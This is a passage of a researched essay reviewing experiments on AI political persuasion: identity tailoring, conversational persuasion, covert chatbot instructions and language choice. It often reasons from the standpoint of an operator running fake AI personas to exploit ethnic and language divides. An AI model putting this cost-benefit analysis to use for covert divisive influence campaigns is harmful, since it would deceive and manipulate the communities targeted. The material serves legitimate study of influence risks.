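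The limit is tighter in a small language community. If 300,000 people saw the Meta advertisement in their own language and behaved like Americans, about 2,700 would talk to the chatbot and about 130 would change their minds. That could decide a council election but little else. The questions in these experiments were about American policy, and a conversation about the listener's own language or religion might be much more or much less persuasive.

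In the unpaid Meta trial, 99 per cent of the cost of each conversation went on finding someone to talk to. Cheaper models can reduce only the remaining 1 per cent. An organisation whose audience already comes to it, as the Assam BJP's did, avoids much of the cost of finding people.

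## Whether tailoring to identity makes a message more persuasive

A tailored version of a message is worth its 20 cents only if it persuades people whom a general version would have left unmoved.

Arguments about AI persuasion often fail to separate four effects. A text written by a model can change opinions compared with no text. A tailored text can be more persuasive than a general one. The same words can be more persuasive when they seem to come from a member of the reader's own group. A conversation in which the model answers objections can be more persuasive than a text read once. A persona that posts a tailored message and then replies to comments uses all four, so its success would not show which of them mattered.

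Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. The published ratios imply that a 200-word message alone moved opinion by about 7 percentage points. Conversation added 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5.

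Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points of persuasion (95 per cent interval, 0.22 to 0.64). The team tried putting the person's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that came with personal details, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. None of the three methods added more than one point. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points, so the gain from personal information was about the same as that associated with one and a half more claims.

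### Four other tests of tailoring

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested ready-made political advertisements, not generated text, on Americans and used machine learning to work out which advertisement persuaded which kind of person. They then assigned advertisements to new participants on that basis. When all the advertisements argued about the same policy, this strategy beat the alternatives by an average of 70 per cent or more. The gain came mainly from one of the two policies. According to the summary in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), opinion on a universal basic income moved whichever advertisements people saw, while opinion on an immigration measure moved clearly only under microtargeting. The advantage was smaller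 in a second experiment, where the researchers also tailored the choice of policy. MIT News reported that choosing advertisements by one personal attribute worked as well as choosing by several.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 to tailor messages to individual readers. They asked 8,587 Americans about ten attributes, including ethnicity and religious affiliation, and had most of them read one 200-word message about one of four policies. They gave GPT-4 no attributes for some readers, between one and nine true attributes for others, and only false attributes for the rest. They instructed it never to mention the attributes. The table gives the shift in opinion, in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

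| Policy | General message | Tailored to true attributes | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The general message did best on average, though its lead over the correctly tailored one could be chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a rough 95 per cent interval of −3.6 to +0.9 points for the gain from tailoring. The result is therefore consistent with the 0.43 points found in Britain and makes a gain of two or three points unlikely. Tailoring to more attributes brought no clear benefit, and no attribute, including ethnicity and religion, worked better than another. When two critics warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and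 Matz*. Hackenburg and Margetts had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected better methods to find some advantage.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a much larger gain. They ran 600 ten-minute debates in which 900 participants faced either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people (95 per cent interval, 26 to 161 per cent). Without the details, the increase was 22 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The same information did not measurably help human opponents. On the topics that stir the strongest opinions,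 the estimated increase for GPT-4 with personal details was 64 per cent, but the interval (−15 to +216 per cent) was too wide to show whether tailoring works there.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) covered two subjects that divide Americans: immigration (1,862 participants) and the place of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). GPT-4 argued against people's existing opinions. Some participants read a general message and some a tailored one. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued its case or tried to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these four approaches shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the general one. When the model argued its case in conversation, it was also given the participant's background, so tailoring and conversation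 together did no better than a single general message. The study could detect a difference of about 2 points, but not one of 0.43.

### Why the answers differ

Salvi's figure of 81 per cent mixes the gain from tailoring with the model's advantage over human debaters. Comparing GPT-4 with the personal details to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing one estimate by the other (1.812/1.219) gives odds about 49 per cent higher with the details, with a p-value of 0.04 and 150 debates of each kind. Effects that only just reach significance in small experiments tend to be overestimates. Participants also had to defend a side that the researchers picked at random, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, they tended to finish closer to that side. GPT-4 with personal details overcame this tendency, but that may be easier than changing a view that somebody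 has held for years.

Tappin and colleagues had measurements of which advertisements had persuaded which people, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that it guessed badly, since earlier research found that models misjudge the opinions of specific groups and tend to reduce each group to its most common view. A campaign that tested its messages on every group could do better than GPT-4, but it would need test subjects from each group, and they are hard to find in a small community.

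Even perfect knowledge of the audience has a limited value. Let e(m, g) be the shift that message m causes in group g, and s(g) the group's share of the audience. The most that tailoring can gain is

[sum over groups of s(g) × e(best message for g, g)] − [sum over groups of s(g) × e(best single message, g)]

Suppose two groups of equal size hear arguments about a tax. An argument about jobs moves the first group by 7 points and the second by 6. An argument about fairness moves the first by 6 and the second by 6.5. The jobs argument is the best single message, moving the audience by 6.5 points on average. Giving each group the argument that moves it more raises the average to 6.75. Tailoring therefore gains only a quarter of a point, even though both arguments work well. If the same argument were best for both groups, tailoring would gain nothing. Small gains like those in the experiments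 are expected on issues where most people find the same arguments convincing.

The choice of comparison explains some of the more favourable results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports four studies of advertisements that matched the reader's personality, and its authors found a small but consistent advantage. They calculated that a matching advertisement, in place of one with a typical mismatch, would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But this compares a matching advertisement with a mismatched one, and the outcome is how persuasive people judged the advertisement to be. GPT-4's correctly tailored messages also scored higher on average than its wrongly tailored ones, by 1.7 points, while the general message outscored both. (The advantage of matching is hard to remove, for what it is worth: Carrella, Simchon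 and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings in three studies.)

### The cost of addressing the wrong group

Hersh and Schaffner surveyed four groups of potential voters, showing them messages from an invented congressional candidate called Williams (*Barack and Mitt, take note*, Yale Alumni Magazine). Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general one, and people outside the group who saw the appeal penalised the candidate enough to cancel the benefit of targeting (*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, 2013).

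The cost depends on how often the sender gets the group wrong. Say that tailoring gains g points over a general message when the sender has identified the reader correctly and loses c points otherwise. If the sender is wrong about a share r of readers, tailoring pays only when (1 − r)g > rc, or

r < g/(g + c)

Tailoring beats a general message only if r, the share of readers whose identity is guessed wrongly, stays below about 12 per cent. This assumes the British gain of 0.43 points for correct tailoring and a loss of 3.1 points for wrong tailoring, the margin by which GPT-4's general messages beat its wrongly tailored ones. If the loss were only 1 point, the limit would be 30 per cent. The first limit is probably too strict, because the numbers come from different countries and formats, and the wrongly tailored messages often relied on several false attributes at once. Still, a sender can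 easily exceed it. An operator who guessed readers' ethnicity from their surnames, and did no better than the viewers in Mali, would misidentify a quarter of them, twice the first limit.

Hidden tailoring and open appeals also fail in different ways. A reader who gets an argument meant for somebody else may find it weak. A candidate who openly promises something to one ethnic group shows everyone else which group the candidate favors, which is the risk party B ran in the invented election. Using private channels or a language that few outsiders can read lowers this risk.

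### What models write for different groups

A model can also address the right group and still misjudge it. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 to write short messages for or against fossil fuels, each for men or women in one of four age groups. In the main test of 1,320 messages, the prompts also specified the reader's region of the United States and the theme to use.

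All three models wrote to men with more certainty, using words such as "will" and "must", and hedged more with women. GPT-4o typically used words like "market" and "pride" in messages to men and "comfort" and "home" in messages to women. In a smaller set of 48 messages without regions or themes, the odds of GPT-4o and Llama using warm words were about six times as high for people over 65 as for everyone else, though the set is too small to trust the exact figure. The differences between messages to men and women grew when the models received more context, which suggests that a campaign with more data about its readers would get more stereotyped text.

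Some of the writing was clumsy enough to expose the campaign. One message from Mistral's model addressed its readers as "Men aged 45–64", which reads like a database label. GPT-4's tailored messages may have had a milder form of this problem. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people who read the tailored messages were 3 points more likely to suspect a machine wrote them than people who read the general ones.

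Islam's audit measured the wording of messages without testing them on readers, so it does not show whether stereotypes lose votes. It also covered only age and gender. Models have far more information about American men and women than about Tumbuka speakers or Flemish pensioners, so the messages they tailor to the latter are unlikely to be subtler. That is an inference, and nobody has run the same audit on ethnic or religious groups in a divided society.

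### A speaker from the reader's own side

Cues about a message's source may matter more than its arguments. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested what they call partisan role-play. They had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican would, using the party's language and values without naming the party, and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. The messages were about vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged.

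A message in the voice of the reader's own party was not reliably more persuasive than one in the voice of the other party. The difference was 1.7 points for messages in favour of a position and 0.6 points for messages against, and both could be due to chance. Messages in the voice of the reader's party also did not reliably beat those GPT-4 wrote without a role. Matching the reader's party did work better than matching the opposing party in two of the six combinations of issue and side, by 4.3 points for the argument that elections are rigged and 3.7 points for the argument against vaccine mandates. The American right makes both arguments, and both depend on distrust of official institutions. The speaker's identity may matter most for arguments of this kind.

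But readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 per cent of the time, so many read a message imitating their own side without recognising it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 imitated parties poorly when it could not use a label, but it is weak evidence about what happens when readers know that the speaker is one of them. An operator can signal a shared identity more simply than through style, for example with a surname, which Dunning and Harrison varied in Mali.

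Out-group labels on chatbots have had less effect on persuasion than one might expect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot for three rounds. Half heard that it was DiscoveryAI, built by an American company, and half that it was the Chinese ZhengheAI, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. Before the conversation, those given the Chinese label expressed less trust in the chatbot's honesty and good intentions, though not in its competence.

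The study can rule out only a label effect of roughly 5 points or more, about half of the total shift. The evidence that the label made no difference was also weaker for the political topic, government surveillance, than for the other topic, whether social media makes people stupid. People may also respond differently to a chatbot with a Chinese developer than to a Chinese person arguing about a dispute between the two countries. Similarly, a Tamil reader might judge a Sinhalese speaker's tax argument on its merits and still reject the speaker's view of the language law.

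### Conversation and action

The advantage of conversation does not seem to depend on knowing who the listener is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models beat ordinary British survey participants by 8.2 points, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

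The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. Replies in comment threads are short anyway, which limits what an AI persona can achieve there. It would argue about as well as a coached champion, and an operator could run thousands of personas, but they could not overwhelm each opponent with facts.

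Changing opinions may also be the wrong goal for a campaign built on identity, because its supporters often agree already and need a reason to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to give a name and email address on a separate website. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

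The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated in both studies. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Of eight persuasion strategies in the second study, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signatures most, by 23.7 points. The combination included identity labelling, which links an action to the kind of person the listener is. Identity labelling raised signatures by about as much as the other approaches tested.

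These results weaken the argument that tailored identity messages can be dismissed because tailoring barely changes opinions. Laitin found that language grievances are associated with protest, and a campaign could bring existing sympathisers onto the streets without changing any opinion rating on a 0 to 100 scale. However, the petitions did not concern group conflicts, and signing one is much easier than joining a demonstration.

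### When people have not agreed to a debate

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to read or talk about a subject chosen for them. Velez and colleagues also paid people, but let them choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other everyday features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used it without such instructions, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

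Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved it by 0.36. When opinion is expressed as a vote on a basic income of 1,500 dollars a month, the covert campaign shifted support by 1 percentage point (95 per cent interval, −1.6 to 3.7) and the conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share rose to 60 per cent. Even if the whole effect came from those 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently has much less effect than an argument. A similar instruction about social media did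 work, with an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, when participants were paid to discuss that subject.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI, and their users raised immigration and abortion less often. How often a language dispute would come up depends on the place. In a town where parents are fighting over the local school, people might mention the dispute every day. A social media persona can raise it unprompted, but people can scroll past its posts much more easily than they can ignore a chatbot they have asked a question.

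### Whether identity appeals behave like policy arguments

None of these experiments tested a message that set one language, ethnic or religious group against another. The table lists the role identity played in each.

| Experiment | Identity involved | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Demographic and political attributes | To choose an advertisement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ethnicity and religion, among ten attributes | To shape a text that never mentioned them |
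| Salvi and colleagues | Ethnicity, among six attributes | To help an opponent prepare arguments |
| Argyle and colleagues | Race and religion, among others | To shape a text that never mentioned them |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (707 issues) | Age, gender and politics, among others | To shape a conversation |
| Hersh and Schaffner | Membership of a voter group | A candidate openly appealed to the group |
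| Hackenburg and colleagues (role-play) | Party | The model imitated its voice |
| Liu and colleagues | Nationality of a chatbot's maker | A label in the introduction |

Language as an identity is missing altogether, and Hackenburg and Margetts accepted only participants whose first language was English. (Experiments that vary the language of the message exist, but they ask a different question.)

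There is good reason to expect identity appeals to behave like the policy arguments in these studies. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and Margetts found that people of different backgrounds mostly respond to the same message in the same direction. Giving GPT-4 a reader's ethnicity or religion helped it no more than giving it any other attribute. On immigration, the subject closest to an identity divide, Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailoring. In the 707-issue experiments, models that recast an argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than models simply told to be persuasive. Members of a minority also know their own grievances better than a model does, and sounding false could weaken an appeal to those grievances more than it would weaken an argument about taxes.

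However, the experiments may understate how much tailoring to identity matters. Argyle and colleagues deliberately left out explicit group cues because earlier work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock and others had found that information persuades people reliably only when no strong cue reveals which group the speaker belongs to. Most of the AI studies also left out such cues, though not necessarily for that reason, so they tested tailored arguments without the group cues that identity politics depends on. Tappin's results also support this view, since targeting mattered for the immigration measure and hardly at all for basic income. None of the studies measured salience, which is what a wedge issue changes.

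The strongest reason to expect a difference comes from the formula for the gain from tailoring. Suppose the two language groups, X and Y, are of equal size. A promise to teach in X's language raises party B's support by 7 points among X voters and lowers it by 5 among Y voters, and a promise to teach in Y's language does the reverse. A vague promise of better schools adds 2 points in both groups, which makes it the best single message. Sending each group its own promise gains 7 points, so tailoring adds 5 points, twenty times as much as in the tax example. Even if a quarter of the messages reached the wrong group, party B would gain 0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 5 = 4 points. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that a promise would raise support in one group and lower it in the other where each group wants what the other rejects, as Rabushka and Shepsle assumed.

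On balance, the second case is more convincing about the direction of the difference, but no experiment has measured its size. The gain would also disappear if every voter eventually saw both promises and the effects simply added up. Each group would then move by 7 − 5 = 2 points, and party B would have done as well with the vague promise. Tailoring along a divide therefore works best where the two sides already read different newspapers and talk in different chat groups, and where nobody translates for the other side.

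## What the language of a message adds, and how well models write smaller languages

Party B's two promises about schools would differ in language as well as content, because each would be in its own group's language. To measure the effect of language alone, researchers have changed the language of a political message while keeping its content the same. They found gains large enough to decide elections in some places and no gains in others. In one pair of experiments, the gain depended on how well the speaker spoke the language.

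### The same speech in two languages

The Isan people of north-eastern Thailand make up almost 30 per cent of the country's population and speak a form of Lao at home, but politicians mostly use standard Thai. *The effect of language on voter opinion* (Ricks, 2020) compared formal Thai, informal Thai and the local ethnic language in a survey experiment. Listeners thought a speaker of formal Thai was well educated and ready for national office, but felt socially distant from him. He seemed more like one of their own when he spoke informal Thai, and much more so when he spoke the ethnic language, which also won him more electoral support than formal Thai did.

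In an online repeat of the test in May 2020, 400 Isan speakers listened to a two-minute speech, about half hearing it in Isan and the rest in standard Thai. One actor recorded both versions, and listeners learned nothing else about the speaker. Of those who heard Isan, 70 per cent said they would consider voting for him, compared with 56 per cent of those who heard Thai. They were also more likely to think he came from their region (86 per cent compared with 47 per cent). Speaking Isan did not make him seem better educated or better prepared for office.

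The online test also found a similar result among Javanese speakers in Indonesia. The Javanese are the country's dominant group, so a language's appeal doesn't depend on its speakers being a weaker group. Among Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, it made no difference whether the man spoke Tagalog or English. Tagalog is the basis of the national language, and other groups learn it at school, so speaking it reveals little about which group a person belongs to.

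In *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, Flores and Coppock (2018) found three U.S. candidates who had made the same advertisement in English and Spanish: Jeb Bush, who was running for the Republican presidential nomination, and Filemon Vela, a Democrat, and Mike Coffman, a Republican, who were running for Congress. In 2016 the researchers showed either the English or the Spanish version to bilingual Latinos (1,862 for Bush and 1,681 for the other two). They also showed the Vela and Coffman advertisements to 1,344 people who did not speak Spanish.

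| Speaker | Listeners | Languages compared | Change in support from the first, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed man, Thailand | Isan speakers | Isan, Thai | +14 |
| Unnamed man, Indonesia | Javanese speakers | Javanese, Indonesian | +11 |
| Unnamed man, Philippines | Tagalog speakers | Tagalog, English | 0 |
| Bush | Bilingual Latinos | Spanish, English | +4.9 |
| Vela | Bilingual Latinos | Spanish, English | +4.9 |
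| Coffman | Bilingual Latinos | Spanish, English | +0.3 |
| Vela | English speakers | Spanish, English | −2.0 (could be chance) |
| Coffman | English speakers | Spanish, English | −18.7 |

The Asian figures overstate the difference between the regions, because saying you would consider voting for an unknown man is easier than picking a candidate over a named opponent. Flores and Coppock could only guess why Coffman gained nothing among bilinguals. They suggest Bush's Spanish may have seemed more sincere because many people know his wife is of Mexican descent. They also cite two randomised turnout campaigns in which Spanish appeals worked no better than the same appeals in English, even among people who mainly spoke Spanish.

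### A sign of the speaker, or a trigger for the listener

The language of a message can persuade as a source cue, because listeners infer from it who is speaking and whether that person is one of them. It can also bring to mind the identity listeners associate with that language, so that they judge politics as members of that group.

The best evidence for the second mechanism comes from experiments in which no politician speaks. For *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018), Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits studied bilinguals in Estonia, which has a large Russian-speaking minority. People assigned to an interview in the minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important political issue and were more likely to correctly name the party that opposed minorities. Flores and Coppock found something similar when they gave half their bilingual participants the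 whole survey in Spanish. Taking the survey in Spanish raised support for Vela, who is Latino, by 7.3 points whichever advertisement people had seen, but did not change support for Bush and Coffman. People who answered in Spanish also felt more strongly that what happens to Latinos in general affects their own lives.

These are changes in salience. In the invented election, a persona that chatted with X voters in their own language about football might make the school dispute matter slightly more to them before it mentioned schools. The effect may be brief, though, since the researchers measured it within a single interview. It is probably also smaller for people who mostly use the minority language, because a message in that language is not a new reminder of it.

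The language of an interview may affect people's answers partly for reasons unrelated to identity. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, Pérez and Tavits interviewed Estonian–Russian bilinguals and found that they supported policies with distant benefits more strongly when they answered in Estonian, which has no future tense.

The strongest evidence for the first mechanism is a pair of experiments that varied how well a candidate spoke Spanish. In *Se Habla Español*, Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2023) invented a state legislator, either a white man named Josh Martin or a Latino man named Josué Martínez. Participants heard a short speech, either entirely in English or with two sentences in Spanish. One bilingual actor recorded the Spanish twice, once with a native accent and once with an American one. The researchers combined answers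 about voting, trust, liking and representation into a single rating, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Among 503 Hispanic participants in the first experiment, Martin's rating rose from 44 in English to 63 in native-sounding Spanish. In the second, with about 1,000, it rose from 59 to 65. When he spoke Spanish with an American accent, he did no better than in English. Martínez began with an advantage from his name but lost it when he spoke Spanish with an American accent. His rating was not reliably higher in native-sounding Spanish than in English.

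Participants seem to have treated good Spanish as proof of a connection. In the second experiment, they judged a candidate with a native accent more able and more willing to represent Hispanics. Both recordings used the same words, so the accent should have mattered little if the Spanish had worked mainly by bringing a Latino identity to mind.

For an operator who invents speakers, Martínez is the more useful comparison. A persona that claims to belong to a language group gains nothing just by being understood, and it could lose a good deal by sounding foreign. A politician who openly uses a machine translation, as Modi did for his Tamil audience, doesn't claim to belong to the group. Voice cloning could also give any candidate the benefit of a native-sounding accent. Zárate and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of the 62 white candidates who used Spanish in advertisements for the US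 House between 2010 and 2018 had one.

### Backlash from people who do not speak the language

Coffman's Spanish advertisement reduced his support by 18.7 points among people who spoke only English, with similar losses among Republicans and Democrats. Vela's reduced his support only slightly, but the share of these viewers who thought he cared about people like them fell by 15 points, as it did for Coffman. This is partly because the viewers could not understand the advertisement and so did not learn why they should vote for the candidate.

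Zárate and colleagues also expected a backlash among white participants but did not find one. In their first, more liberal sample, native-sounding Spanish raised the ratings. Listeners heard only two Spanish sentences in an otherwise English speech and knew that the candidate's district was 70.8 per cent Latino, so they could follow him and see why he used Spanish. Flores and Coppock's viewers had neither advantage. A few phrases in a minority language therefore seem much less likely to provoke a backlash than a whole message in it, at least in the United States. Even two sentences might offend people in places where the language of schools has been disputed for decades.

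Flores and Coppock worked out what this means for a campaign, using a gain of 5 points among bilinguals and a loss of 15 among English speakers. Let b be the share of bilinguals in the electorate and r the chance that an English speaker sees the Spanish version. The Spanish version pays if 5b > 15(1 − b)r, or

r < b/(3(1 − b))

If a fifth of voters are bilingual, the campaign can tolerate reaching about 8 per cent of the English speakers by mistake, rising to a third if half of voters are bilingual. An operator behind an invented persona has less to worry about, because outsiders will be angry at somebody who does not exist. An operator who wants to inflame both sides may welcome that anger.

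### Whether models can write like a native speaker

Evidence on this question is better for large languages than for small ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, had people write advertisements for the wildlife charity WWF in English and Spanish with the help of a model from Meta's Llama 3.1 series. Other participants then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were about the same whether a person, a model or the two together had written the text, though there were signs that people writing alone raised slightly less. Donors seem to have paid little attention to the wording of any version, so the test could not easily have exposed bad Spanish, although the model may have written well in both languages.

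Two other results are more directly relevant to human-machine teams. People who used the Spanish assistant first relied less on the English one afterwards, as if its weaknesses in one language applied to the other. An operator who sees poor drafts in a smaller language might likewise give up on a tool that writes well in the larger one. Readers could not reliably tell generated advertisements from human ones, but Spanish-speaking women who believed a machine had written theirs gave substantially less. A clumsy sentence could therefore make an advertisement less effective just by leading readers to suspect that a machine wrote it.

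Biswas and colleagues collect figures on how models from 2023 handled English and Spanish. English made up 79 per cent of the training text of Google's PaLM 2, and Spanish about 2 per cent. One small Llama 2 model correctly defined 42 out of 100 Spanish words but used 3 out of 100 properly in context. The larger GPT-4 scored almost as well on a standard exam in Spanish (84 per cent) as in English (85.5 per cent), so the gap can nearly close for strong models in large languages. Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, and these results are therefore weak evidence of how well models write Luxembourgish or Tumbuka.

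Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers, and almost all Luxembourgers are also fluent in French or German. It became an official language only in 1984, and people still argue about its place. Luxembourgish speakers often quote the phrase *En français, s'il vous plaît* ("In French, please") as a sign that newcomers refuse to integrate. It is the reply of French-speaking shop and restaurant staff to customers who address them in Luxembourgish. A divisive campaign would look for this kind of grievance.

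In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise such arguments. They split 300 reader comments from the national broadcaster's website into 1,524 sentences and sorted by hand those that made a point about language into five categories: national identity, the survival of the language, what newcomers must do to belong, who is to blame for the situation, and the status each language deserves. They then gave models the same task, with definitions and examples. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on each category, taking off marks for missing sentences that belonged in it and for including ones that did not.

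GPT-5 did best, averaging 0.50 across the categories. DeepSeek's model averaged 0.48, Alibaba's 0.38 and Mistral's 0.35. Milano and colleagues conclude that models are useful for picking out comments that express a view about language but are not yet good at telling one kind of argument from another.

Translating the comments into English raised GPT-5's average only to 0.54 and lowered DeepSeek's to 0.45, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary was not the main problem. Part of the difficulty lies in the task, since the two experts who sorted the sentences agreed on only 78 per cent of them at first. The rest may come from not knowing what a remark means locally. An operator who asked a model to summarise what annoys Luxembourgers would learn that language does, but might get wrong whom they blame. A local party would know whether it is the government, the employers or the commuters from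 France.

Bengali has far more speakers than Luxembourgish, but there is relatively little research on how models handle politics in it. In *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025) had the model respond in Bengali to political discussions as a Hindu or a Muslim, an Indian or a Bangladeshi, and someone on the left or the right. They compared each set of responses with those of a persona described only as Bengali. GPT-4's Bengali responses leaned left, and the lean was significantly associated with the Muslim identity.

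An operator asking for a Muslim persona would therefore tend to get a left-leaning one, which would poorly suit supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami, Bangladesh's Islamist party. Those supporters would notice the mismatch sooner than an operator who could not read Bengali. The finding comes from one older model, and a more detailed instruction might correct the mismatch. But it resembles the stereotyping that Islam's study found in messages for American men and women, here involving religion and nationality, the identities along which British India was partitioned.

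All these studies test how well a model reads a language or which opinions it expresses in that language. It is harder to score whether a native speaker would think a neighbour wrote the text, but Zárate's results suggest that this is what matters, so an operator still has to pay a reader of the language to check. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) cites evidence that safety training is also weaker in languages with little text.

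### When the answer depends on the language of the question

Two groups can also receive different messages without anyone intending it if each asks the same model about the same dispute in its own language.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured this for the war in Ukraine. He wrote ten pairs of statements, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version, and had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate how much they agreed with each statement in 112 languages, ten times per language, for a total of 67,200 ratings. He then subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

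The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much more strongly in some than in others. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A balance of −70 could mean, for example, average agreement of 20 with the Russian side and 90 with the Ukrainian side. The Ukrainian and Russian results differ by about 25 points.

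Chupilkin also gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these scores with the countries' politics. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores had more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and were less likely to back Ukraine in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, those with more Russia-leaning scores gave less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71).

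The map is least reliable for smaller languages. A model that only half understands a statement will probably give it a middling rating, whichever side the statement favours. Because every balance is negative, middling ratings pull the score towards zero, which on this scale counts as leaning towards Russia. Some of the apparent lean towards Russia in Sango or Lao could therefore be poor comprehension. That doesn't explain the scores in Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text, so the gaps between the large languages are more convincing than the map's colours in central Africa.

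*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, including disputes over Kashmir and the Aegean islands, and found that the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Changing the language shifted their positions more than rewording the question or supplying arguments for the other side did. No method changed any model's view that the Palestinians are oppressed. Many of the questions asked which of two countries was justified, and a forced choice like this can turn a small shift into a complete reversal. Chupilkin, using a graded scale, found a shift without a reversal.

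Models' answers about history show the same pattern in a milder form. Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages and coded 75,896 answers. The models mentioned Popov in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Mentions of Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, were 19 percentage points higher in Chinese. Mentions of Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, were 15 points higher in Portuguese. Asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds of a mention by 80 per cent (95 per cent interval, 33 to 143).

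These differences are mostly in which names appear, since only 4.6 per cent of the answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. Marconi, the Wright brothers and Alexander Graham Bell appeared in at least 98 per cent of answers whatever the language. Someone who asks in Portuguese gets a fuller account than someone who asks in English, but it would be hard to call that difference propaganda.

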